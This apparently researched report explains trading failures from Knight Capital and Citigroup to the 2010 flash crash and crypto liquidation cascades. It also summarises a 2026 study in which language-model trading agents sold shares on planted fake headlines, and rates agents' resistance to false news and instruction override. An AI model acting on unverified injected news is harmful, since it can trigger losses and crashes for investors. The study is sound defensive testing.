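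Firms' public statements could understate or overstate how much their software does alone. Barnes (2026), in *FILS US 2026*, suggests that firms may discuss only their more conservative projects at conferences. A firm with a profitable trading agent has good reason to keep it secret. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, caution that banks' claims about adopting AI lack a clear definition, so a bank may call something an agent when it does very little alone.

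Cryptocurrency traders may move faster than banks, because individuals who connect an agent to their own crypto account don't need approval from a bank's risk department. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) reports that bots already trade on crypto exchanges and that the head of the analytics company Nansen expects trading through agents to be the norm by 2028, though that is a forecast from someone in the industry.

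## How much damage can one faulty program do before anyone stops it?

One faulty program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour. It repeats its mistake until someone notices, works out what to do and stops it, and each step can take minutes. On 1 August 2012, a program at the broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

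### One server out of eight

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what the SEC, the American markets regulator, found had gone wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The program was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

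In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order that determined which feature the router ran. A "yes" would start the new feature on servers with the new code, but would start Power Peg on any server with the old code.

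The router ran on eight servers. A technician copied the new code to seven of them and missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

Suppose a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the eighth server bought them 100 at a time. After ten purchases the order was complete, and a working counter would have stopped the server. Without one, the server kept buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't send that information to the router.

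The eighth server, and later others, turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. Its own trading also moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

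### The warnings and the repair

Knight had a chance to prevent all this. An internal system began emailing staff at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30. It sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these had come from.

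Knight's technicians then searched for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

Knight's staff noticed the problem early and spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand it. They could have disconnected the router without understanding the problem, but Knight had no procedure specifying when to do so.

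In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had accidentally quoted prices based on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### What a faster stop would have saved

Forty-five minutes is 2,700 seconds, so Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second. The table shows what it would have lost at this rate if someone had stopped the router sooner.

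| Router stopped after | Loss at the average rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $170,000 | $459.8 million |
| 10 seconds | $1.7 million | $458.3 million |
| 1 minute | $10.2 million | $449.8 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 20 minutes | $204 million | $256 million |

Knight's real losses built up unevenly, depending on how prices moved and what it later got for the positions. They probably grew faster towards the end, because more servers were running the old code and the positions were larger. If so, an early stop would have saved even more than the table suggests.

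A working position limit would have stopped the program faster than any person could. At their average growth rate of about $2.5 million a second, the unwanted positions would have passed the account's $2 million limit within the first second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions. The same percentage loss on $2 million would have been only about $140,000.

The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule on pre-trade checks. This was less than 3% of what the mistake had cost.

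### 58 million in the wrong box

The Citigroup incident began with a human error. On 2 May 2022 a trader at the bank's London-based subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box, and each unit was worth more than $7,600. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), this created an instruction to sell $444 billion of shares, spread over 349 orders in 13 countries.

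A missing price then hid the error. The trader checked a field that showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the screen showed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

The trader then saw a window with 711 warnings, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the regulator that supervises large British banks, explains that 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft, and the trader could dismiss them all with one click, without reading them. A warning about the total value should have stood out, but it stated only that the total could not be found because market data was missing. A final window did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader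 clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created them by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected them, because of closed markets or missing data | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution system suspended them after they had begun trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| They could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

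Citigroup sold about $1.4 billion of shares, including parts of orders it later suspended. The trader had meant to sell about one twenty-fourth of that amount. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes.

The hard blocks let so much through because they checked each order separately. They stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, so an order for $1.9 billion of a single company's shares could pass. Citigroup's New York desk had a $4 billion hard block on the total value of a basket of orders. That block would have stopped the whole basket before the first trade, but Citigroup had never installed it for the London business.

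Another control was set to suspend an order if the share's price moved too far after the order arrived, but it suspended only eight of the orders. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

### Fourteen minutes to cancel

The sales began at 08:56:40 and ended at 09:10:30. Citigroup had two teams that should have noticed them, and neither warned the trader.

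The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, so another team was covering. The execution system sent the covering team 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the team didn't pass them on. As prices fell, it phoned trading desks and checked the news to find out what had happened to the market. A separate team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trading had stopped, and nobody replied.

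The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while checking a risk screen. The trader expected a positive exposure of just over $1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and another three and a half minutes.

Citigroup lost $48 million, an average of about $58,000 a second, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

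Automation turned one wrong number into 349 orders, split those into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges in 13 countries without anyone reading them. If the trader had had to phone brokers, one of them would probably have questioned an order to sell $444 billion of shares. The trader did have to click through two windows, but someone who dismisses 711 warnings at once isn't meaningfully reviewing the order.

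Automation also limited the damage. Automatic controls stopped orders worth about $418 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. The execution program was designed to spread sales over the whole day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in orders it had received. A program that sold everything as fast as possible would have done far more harm.

### When the program works and the news is false

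A program that works as intended can also do damage if its information is wrong. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency. At 1:07 pm they posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share indexes fell by about 1% within minutes, according to the public broadcaster KQED, and then recovered. In 2016 prosecutors charged members of a hacking group that supported Syria's government, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* lists the false tweet among the group's alleged acts.

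ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reported that AP staff disclosed the hack within ten minutes. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes, by which time users had shared the message about 4,000 times. The correction was quick by human standards, but prices had already fallen.

Reuters estimated that the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. That figure counts every share in the index, few of which changed hands during those minutes, so it isn't comparable with Knight's $460 million loss. People who sold near the bottom lost money to those who bought from them, and everyone else ended up roughly where they started.

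It isn't clear how much of the fall was due to programs. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, reports that some trading firms already used software that scored news stories as positive or negative. But Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, found that the first fast traders reacted about 15 seconds after the tweet. A program that read tweets would normally have reacted within milliseconds, so Hunsader thought that people sold first and programs then followed the falling price. Joe Saluzzi of the broker Themis Trading said that high-speed programs almost certainly made the fall so fast, according to Zarroli (2013), in *Fake Tweet Causes Financial Markets To Drop*. Both could be right if people started the selling and programs accelerated it. Karppi and Crawford, in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, say it is difficult to establish what caused what, partly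 because firms keep their programs secret.

False news can move markets without a hacker. In April 2025, a report spread that President Trump might pause his new tariffs, apparently because someone misinterpreted an official's comment. Shares swung by 8% in about 30 minutes, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). GBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) describes how an X account with more than 850,000 followers posted the claim, commentators discussed it live on the business channel CNBC, and Reuters then published it, citing CNBC. A program that waited for a second source would have found one that was only repeating the first.

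### AI traders and fake headlines

AI agents read news, so false reports are a particular danger for them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) presents an assessment method called FARSIGHT and applies it to 15 trading agents from academic papers. It rates each design on nine measures. Four cover robustness: anticipating a crash, reacting quickly, containing losses and recovering afterwards. The other five cover security, including resistance to false information and to attempts to override the agent's instructions.

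No design got full marks on any measure of robustness, and 39 of the 60 robustness ratings were the lowest possible. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and the most popular agent, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. None of the papers described both tracking where a news item came from and checking it against a second source.

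A low rating means that a paper didn't describe a safeguard, though a working version might still have one. Wang and Saxena also examined the published code of seven of the agents and found no limit on positions or losses enforced outside the language model. The code also couldn't send orders to a broker, so these were research prototypes, and anyone who connected one to a real account could add limits. The ratings also involve some judgement. A language model that scored the same papers disagreed with the human experts on 53% of the ratings.

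Wang and Saxena then tested how language models react to news. They gave three models a position of 300 shares, recent prices and, in half the cases, an unsourced report that the company's accounts were under investigation. DeepSeek's model and Google's Gemini sold every time they were given the report, and OpenAI's Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

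The models also received real hoaxes from the past. All three always sold on a fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000. On the AP tweet, DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases and Gemini in 96%, while Luna almost always held its shares and usually said that the news needed confirmation. Gemini's 96% was for a version that replaced Obama's name with "the President". With the name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It seems to have recalled the event instead of judging whether the claim was plausible, and recall wouldn't help with a new hoax.

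### Four hundred copies of one decision

A single agent with 300 shares can't do much harm. But hundreds of agents that use the same model behave much like one program with hundreds of accounts, so Wang and Saxena put them in a simulated market for a share worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, with the same probabilities of buying and selling as in the tests. Other traders bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above $100.

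After the fake headline, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200 and all runs with 300 or more. Wang and Saxena call this a flash crash, a large fall that mostly reverses within minutes. They also tested two waves of selling that the agents didn't start, and three possible safeguards. The table shows the average deepest fall in price.

| | Fake headline | Moderate selling | Heavy selling |
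|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, no safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| With an automatic ten-minute halt after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| With hard limits on positions and losses | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| With a second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

Requiring a second source prevented the crash after the fake headline but had no effect on the other two crashes, because the agents in those were reacting to prices. The halt worked in all three cases, but it also sometimes stopped trading in calm markets.

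The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on what an agent does when it reaches the limit. In the table, an agent that reached its limit stopped trading. When Wang and Saxena made the agents sell their shares instead, the price collapsed by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales pushed more agents to their limits.

The results depend on the market's depth and on the agents' similarity and timing. The simulated market was so thin that selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but they would all have to own the same share and make decisions in the same way. When each agent made decisions at its own interval of between one and ten minutes,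 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did in 97%.

The simulated agents were also much simpler than the 15 published designs, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular design would cause a crash. TradingAgents now defaults to a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, which might react differently.

### Different mistakes and the same delay

In all three historical cases, a person or system had the information needed to prevent most of the damage, but that information didn't reach anything that could block the orders in time.

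| | Knight Capital | Citigroup | AP tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mistake | Old code on one server | A number in the wrong box | A false report |
| Early evidence | 97 emails | 711 warnings, then 284 alerts | AP's staff knew they hadn't written it |
| Time to stop or correct it | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes | Up to 10 minutes |
| Who lost money | Knight, more than $460 million | Citigroup, $48 million | Whoever sold near the bottom |

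The cases differ in what could have stopped them. At Knight and Citigroup, the orders were far larger than the firms had intended, so a program could have caught them by comparing a total with a fixed limit. In 2013, each firm's sales may have been normal in size, and only the news was wrong. Disconnecting one firm would not have helped much, because others would have kept selling. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, hard limits failed to prevent a crash in 6% of the fake-headline runs with 400 agents, because the agents sold before any of them had lost money.

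## How do many fast programs cause a crash that none of them intended?

A crash can start when one program's selling lowers the price enough to make other programs sell or stop buying. Their reactions lower the price further, which makes more programs react. Each program may be following a rule that makes sense for its owner.

### How a $1 fall becomes a $3.25 fall

Suppose a share trades at $100 and five market makers are bidding for it. Each buys 200 shares for every ten cents the price falls, so together they buy 1,000. Three of them stop buying once they hold 1,000 shares, a fourth stops at 3,500, and the fifth has a higher limit.

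An investor sells 10,000 shares in two equal parts. Other investors have placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. These orders will sell 3,000 shares if the price falls to $98.50.

| Who sells | Shares sold | Market makers still buying | Shares that move the price ten cents | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The investor | 5,000 | 5 | 1,000 | $99.50 |
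| The investor again | 5,000 | 2 | 400 | $98.25 |
| Stop-loss orders | 3,000 | 1 | 200 | $96.75 |

The second sale is the same size as the first but moves the price two and a half times as far, because three market makers have reached their limits. It also sets off the stop-loss orders, and by then only one market maker is left to buy.

If all five had kept bidding, the investor's sale of 10,000 shares would have lowered the price by $1.00 without triggering the stop-loss orders. Because of the limits and the automatic selling, the price fell by $3.25 instead.

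Firms have good reason to set these limits. A market maker earns a cent or two per share, so a large holding in a falling market can cost it weeks of income, and Knight Capital's losses show the danger of having no working limit. But a firm that reaches its limit stops buying, and a large sale can push many firms to their limits at about the same time.

Nothing about the company has changed, so the price can recover once the selling stops. But some of the buyers who would find the share cheap at $96.75 are people, who need time to notice the fall and check that no bad news caused it.

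### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The best-known flash crash hit American futures and shares on 6 May 2010. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large companies was almost 9% below its opening level, and it recovered most of the sudden drop within about 15 minutes (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012, *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*).

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the CFTC, the American futures regulator, released jointly with the SEC that September. It centres on the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index that trades only at CME. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000. All times are New York time.

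| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to offset the risk of shares it owns |
| 2:32–2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them as the price falls quickly |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' waiting orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning, and CME's system pauses trading |
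| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies, and it soon begins to rise |
| 2:40–3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to where it was before the drop |

The fund's program was set to sell contracts at 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly that completed the order.

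On the three previous days, the market had traded about 5,900 E-minis a minute. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken well over two hours to finish. Instead, it sold 35,000 in about 13 minutes. That is roughly 2,700 a minute, or five times as fast.

The rule used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. In the last seconds before the pause, fast traders were largely passing the same contracts among themselves, which the official report compares to a game of hot potato. That raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts, and the program was set to sell faster as volume rose.

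### Five seconds in Chicago and a penny in New York

CME's system pauses trading when a chain of stop-loss orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, about half a percent at the time. During the pause, traders can still place, change and cancel orders. An auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

CME Group (2010) said the pause led to the rally that followed by letting traders supply badly needed liquidity. CME has an interest in praising its own system, but the timing supports its account, because the price steadied as soon as trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what has happened, but programs had plenty of time to post new bids while selling couldn't push the price down.

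The pause covered only the E-mini futures contract. Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to rise, because their market makers had withdrawn and small investors' stop-loss orders were still arriving. Some of those orders were matched with stub quotes, which market makers posted at absurd prices, such as a bid of one cent, to meet a duty to quote without expecting anyone to accept. Some shares traded for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

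The exchanges later cancelled trades priced at least 60% away from the earlier price, so someone whose stop-loss order had sold at a 55% loss didn't get the shares back.

### What the fast traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records that identified every account trading the E-mini from 3 to 6 May. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. They classified the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200 accounts, as market makers.

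Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The fast traders couldn't have absorbed that difference without going many times over their usual limits.

Most of the surplus went to other traders, many of whom were probably buying futures and selling the matching shares. This kept the two prices in line, but it also carried the selling from Chicago to the stock market.

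The high-frequency traders bought at first as the price fell. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts by accepting other traders' bids, and the price dropped further. Kirilenko and colleagues compared how traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second, during the fall and on the three days before. They found no significant change for the high-frequency traders, but they did find one for the slower market makers.

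In normal trading, the fast traders tended to take the last cheap offers just before the price rose, which is how a sniper of stale quotes would behave, rather than a textbook market maker. From 3 to 5 May, they accounted for 34% of the buying that accepted sellers' offers at the best price, but 58% of it in the last 100 contracts before that price rose. They behaved similarly on the day of the crash.

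This is good evidence that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash, but weaker evidence that they did little to deepen it. Taking the last few offers at a price may do little harm when thousands more are waiting behind them, but it does much more harm when the order book is almost empty. Thirteen minutes is also a short time to detect a change in behaviour. The records covered only completed trades, so they can't show which traders withdrew their bids, the step that did much of the damage in the example.

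The study and the official report aren't independent of each other either. The report drew on an early version of the study, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC, as employees or contractors, or for the Federal Reserve.

### How much of it was the fund's program?

The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, close to the 34,000 by which long-term selling exceeded long-term buying. If everyone else had acted the same way without it, the two sides would have roughly balanced. This is the strongest reason to treat the program as the main source of pressure.

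The data company Nanex disagreed, blaming the crash on a flood of quotes that delayed the public price feed. Nanex concluded that the program had only posted offers and waited for buyers, and that most of its sales came after the price had hit bottom. Slightly more than half of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at the pause, so the full order size does overstate the selling pressure before then. But a later study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the program's orders were market orders.

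Neither account explains why a market that normally trades billions of dollars of futures an hour ran out of buyers. Large sales need not cause a crash if buyers elsewhere can reach them.

### When markets lose touch with each other

Menkveld and Yueshen's study, also called *The Flash Crash* (2019), argues that the links between markets broke. Normally, if a large sale makes the futures contract cheap, arbitrageurs buy it and sell something equivalent elsewhere, such as the SPY fund, so the seller in Chicago is in effect selling to buyers in New York too. If the arbitrageurs stop, a large seller "only meets local buyers", as Menkveld (2017) puts it.

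A broken link shows up as different prices for the same thing in different places. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices for the same shares diverged between exchanges just before the crash, and the stocks whose prices diverged first were the first to crash.

This helps explain why some shares fell to almost nothing while others didn't. What broke the links is less clear. Arbitrageurs may have withdrawn because prices were already moving too fast, or because they no longer trusted late data. If so, the break was an early symptom of the crash that also made it worse. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive.

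### The trader in west London

In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with helping to cause the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year to wire fraud and to spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel.

Sarao's program placed large sell orders a few steps above the best ask and moved them whenever the price moved, so buyers almost never reached them. Prosecutors said that on 6 May these orders at times made up a fifth or more of all sell orders in the E-mini's book. A program that reads the order book could treat this as heavy selling and lower its own bids, and Sarao could then profit as the price fell.

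The fake orders may well have made the market more fragile that afternoon. But Sarao had turned the program off by about 2:40, five minutes before the lowest price, and had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. Kirilenko and colleagues couldn't test his influence, because orders that never trade don't appear in their records.

So spoofing is hard to defend as the main cause. It could have helped reduce the number of buyers, but the fake orders were gone during the steepest part of the fall, while the fund's program was still selling.

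### Too fast to notice

Individual shares sometimes crash and recover within seconds. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for such events. They counted a crash when the price fell at least ten times before rising and lost more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. They defined spikes the same way, but for rising prices.

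They found 18,520 events, or at least twelve every trading day. Those lasting between 100 and 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting between 900 and 1,000.

Johnson and colleagues mainly argue that the market works differently below human reaction time. The sizes of crashes and spikes that lasted more than a second followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in size made an event rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. They point out that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate.

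Their explanation is crowding. In their model, N traders choose among strategies that react to the last m price moves, and there are 2^(m+1) different strategies. What matters is the number of strategies per trader:

η = 2^(m+1) / N

A program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple, so m is small. With m = 3 there are only 16 strategies for 100 programs, so several programs will use the same one and buy or sell at the same moment without copying one another. With m = 10 there are 2,048 strategies, and few of the 100 programs will use the same one.

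Crowding also makes price fluctuations grow more as traders join the market, because crowded trades add up while independent trades partly cancel out. By the paper's formulas, going from 100 to 400 traders raises the typical fluctuation from about 10 units to 18 when there are 2,048 strategies, and from at least 14 to at least 58 when there are 16.

The model shows that programs could cause sudden jumps without any news or single large order, but not that they caused these jumps. The match with human reaction times is also looser than it seems. If a person needs about a second to notice a fall and react, people could hardly have influenced an event lasting 1.2 seconds, yet such events fall on the "human" side of the line. Johnson and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible and that testing them may require data on who traded.

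### Orders that skip better prices

Golub and colleagues found a more ordinary explanation for many of the same events. They examined the types of order involved in 5,140 of them, from the autumn of 2008 and May 2010.

American rules forbid an exchange from trading at a worse price than the best one on offer elsewhere. But the rules protect only the best price at each exchange, not the offers behind it. Suppose a trader wants to sell 5,000 shares at once, and these are the bids:

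| Bids on exchange A | Bids on exchange B |
|---|---|
| 500 at $50.00 | 500 at $50.00 |
| 1,000 at $49.80 | 5,000 at $49.99 |
| 1,000 at $49.50 | |
| 2,000 at $49.20 | |

The trader can use intermarket sweep orders to have each exchange trade immediately without checking prices elsewhere, but must send enough orders to take every protected best price, which here means selling 500 shares on B. The other 4,500 can go to A, where the price falls 1.6% to $49.20, although B still has buyers for 5,000 shares at $49.99. The trader receives $2,260 less than if the last 4,000 shares had been sold on B.

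On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell by 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. The last 57 of the 58 trades were marked as sweep orders.

Golub and colleagues attributed 68% of the 5,140 events to sweep orders and could not classify 28%. In another 5%, an exchange sent part of an ordinary order elsewhere to take the protected prices, then filled the rest from its own book.

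Johnson and colleagues had argued that a rule was unlikely to be the cause because spikes were about as common as crashes. That is evidence against a rule that applies only to falling prices, but sweep orders can skip better prices in either direction. If sweep orders are the cause, one impatient trader can set off a mini flash crash without many programs being involved.

The order type shows how the price fell, but not why someone was willing to accept such bad prices. One reason may be that better prices often disappear before an order can reach them. In 38% of the events, nobody traded against the best displayed quotes, which suggests that whoever posted them had cancelled them first.

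Golub and colleagues still suspected high-frequency traders, because of the speed and because ordinary investors can't send sweep orders themselves. This evidence is weak, since a broker can use sweep orders to carry out an ordinary investor's sale. Their records also rounded times to 25 milliseconds and didn't identify the traders.

Whoever caused them, the events made trading more expensive for others. Across all exchanges, the average spread rose from 0.24% of the share price in the minute before an event to 0.58% in the minute after.

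*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) extended this research to 2014 and 2021, when programs did almost all the trading. It still describes the causes as controversial and examines whether single large market orders could be one of them.

### One stock or many at once

In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues tested whether fast traders help or leave when prices move sharply. Their test was more direct because the Nasdaq records they used, from 2008 and 2009, identify fast traders.

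During an average extreme price move, these firms supplied more liquidity than they took, buying when others rushed to sell and selling when others rushed to buy. The study found little evidence that they caused the moves. But when several stocks made extreme moves at the same time, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied.

Fast traders may be useful in the small disturbances that happen every day but unreliable in a rare market-wide one, such as that of May 2010, because of their risk limits. If one share falls, a market maker can buy it, sell something related, and still stay under its overall limit. But if fifty shares fall together, all its holdings lose money at once and it has little left to offset the losses.

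The results are averages for an earlier generation of firms. They don't predict what a particular firm will do in the next crash, and most firms that aren't official market makers have no duty to stay in the market.

### How a program closes a borrower's position

In the example at the start, programs sold on an investor's instructions. Cryptocurrency exchanges also run programs that sell a customer's position whether or not the customer agrees.

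Most of this trading uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader deposits only part of a position's value as margin. With $1,000 of margin, a trader can hold a $10,000 position, but a 10% fall in price wipes out the deposit, as *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains. If the price fell further, the trader would owe money.

A crypto exchange often can't pursue the debt for months as a bank could, because its customers may be anonymous and keep their other money out of its reach. It therefore needs rules that a program can carry out immediately, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026). In a liquidation, the program closes the customer's position before the margin runs out. If the customer has bet on a rising price, closing the position means selling.

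Suppose a coin trades at $100. The exchange's program will liquidate Ana's position if the price falls to $95, Ben's at $93 and Chloe's at $91, and each sale lowers the price by $2. Bad news takes the coin to $95, so the program sells Ana's position. That lowers the price to $93, so it sells Ben's. The price falls to $91, and it sells Chloe's. The coin ends up at $89, although the news alone would have triggered only the sale of Ana's position.

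A cascade can stop before everyone has been forced to sell. If each dollar of forced selling triggers another 80 cents on average, the total from the first dollar is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $5. At 50 cents, the total is $2. The total stays finite as long as each dollar triggers less than one more on average. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the largest cascade so far as limited in this way.

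### The forced sales of 10 October 2025

That cascade began when the American government announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) dates the start to 20:50 UTC and reports that Bitcoin fell to 18% below its record high and many smaller coins lost far more.

Margin can also lose value in a crash. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) calls the October event a "collateral-depeg cascade", meaning that a token lost its link to the value it was meant to track. If a trader has deposited such tokens as margin, the position and the deposit both lose value, and each loss brings the trader closer to liquidation.

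When prices fall too quickly, the program may be unable to sell a position before its margin is gone. Someone else then has to bear the loss. Exchanges usually have a reserve for this, and if it isn't enough, they use auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side.

On the exchange Hyperliquid, such closures came to about $2.05 billion that day, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). They came in waves, mostly between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC. One early wave closed $177 million of positions, mainly in less widely traded coins such as PUMP and FARTCOIN. A later one closed $387 million, mainly in Bitcoin and other large coins.

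These closures can remove a trader's protection. Suppose someone owns Bitcoin and has bet against Ether to offset the risk. In a crash, the bet against Ether makes money, so the exchange may close it. The trader then holds Bitcoin without protection while its price is still falling.

### Why nobody knows the true total

Reports of the crash usually say that exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours. This is the value of the positions, not the amount that traders lost. If every position had been ten times the margin, or deposit, behind it, the deposits would have totaled about $1.9 billion.

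The $19 billion figure is the sum of the liquidations that exchanges published, and they didn't publish all of them. Binance's live feed showed at most one liquidation per second for each contract, so if 50 traders lost their positions in the same contract in the same second, 49 were missing. CoinGlass, the data company that produced the figure, warned at the time that the real total was probably much higher. Researchers can't easily fill the gap, because Binance has stopped offering its files of individual liquidations. *Where does the criticality live?* notes this and instead infers forced sales from changes in the number of open contracts and in the direction of trading.

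More complete data can instead lead to overcounting. The trade log used in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* marks each liquidation on both the buyer's and the seller's side of the trade, so simply adding up the marked entries would count every liquidation twice.

The same study shows how hard it would be to predict the next cascade. It discusses one possible warning sign, a change in how strongly each price movement resembles the one before it, across seven cascades from 2022 to 2025. The sign appeared before five of them, but not before the one in February 2025, which followed an earlier tariff announcement, or the record one in October.

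## Do AI agents make fast markets more dangerous?

AI agents could make fast markets more dangerous, mainly because they might react to the same news in the same way. This would leave fast programs with larger one-sided orders to absorb. Researchers have produced this behaviour in simulated markets, but nobody seems to have shown it in a real one. Trading programs might also collude without any agreement, or make money in ways their owners didn't intend. Nearly all the experiments involve slower decisions, so they provide little direct evidence about trading in milliseconds.

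### A thousand agents that act like one

Suppose ten AI agents read the same news, and each buys or sells 1,000 shares. If they decide independently, with equal chances of buying and selling, many of their orders cancel out, and the typical gap between purchases and sales is about 3,200 shares. If they all make the same choice, the gap is 10,000 shares.

The table divides the same 10,000 shares among more agents. A correlation of 0 means one agent's choice doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means their choices always match.

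| Agents | Shares each | Typical gap, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 7,400 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 7,100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 300 | 7,100 | 10,000 |

Adding agents makes the market much calmer if they are independent, but hardly helps if they are similar. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this as a formula for the variance of the agents' average action:

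variance = (1 − ρ) · σ² / N + ρ · σ²

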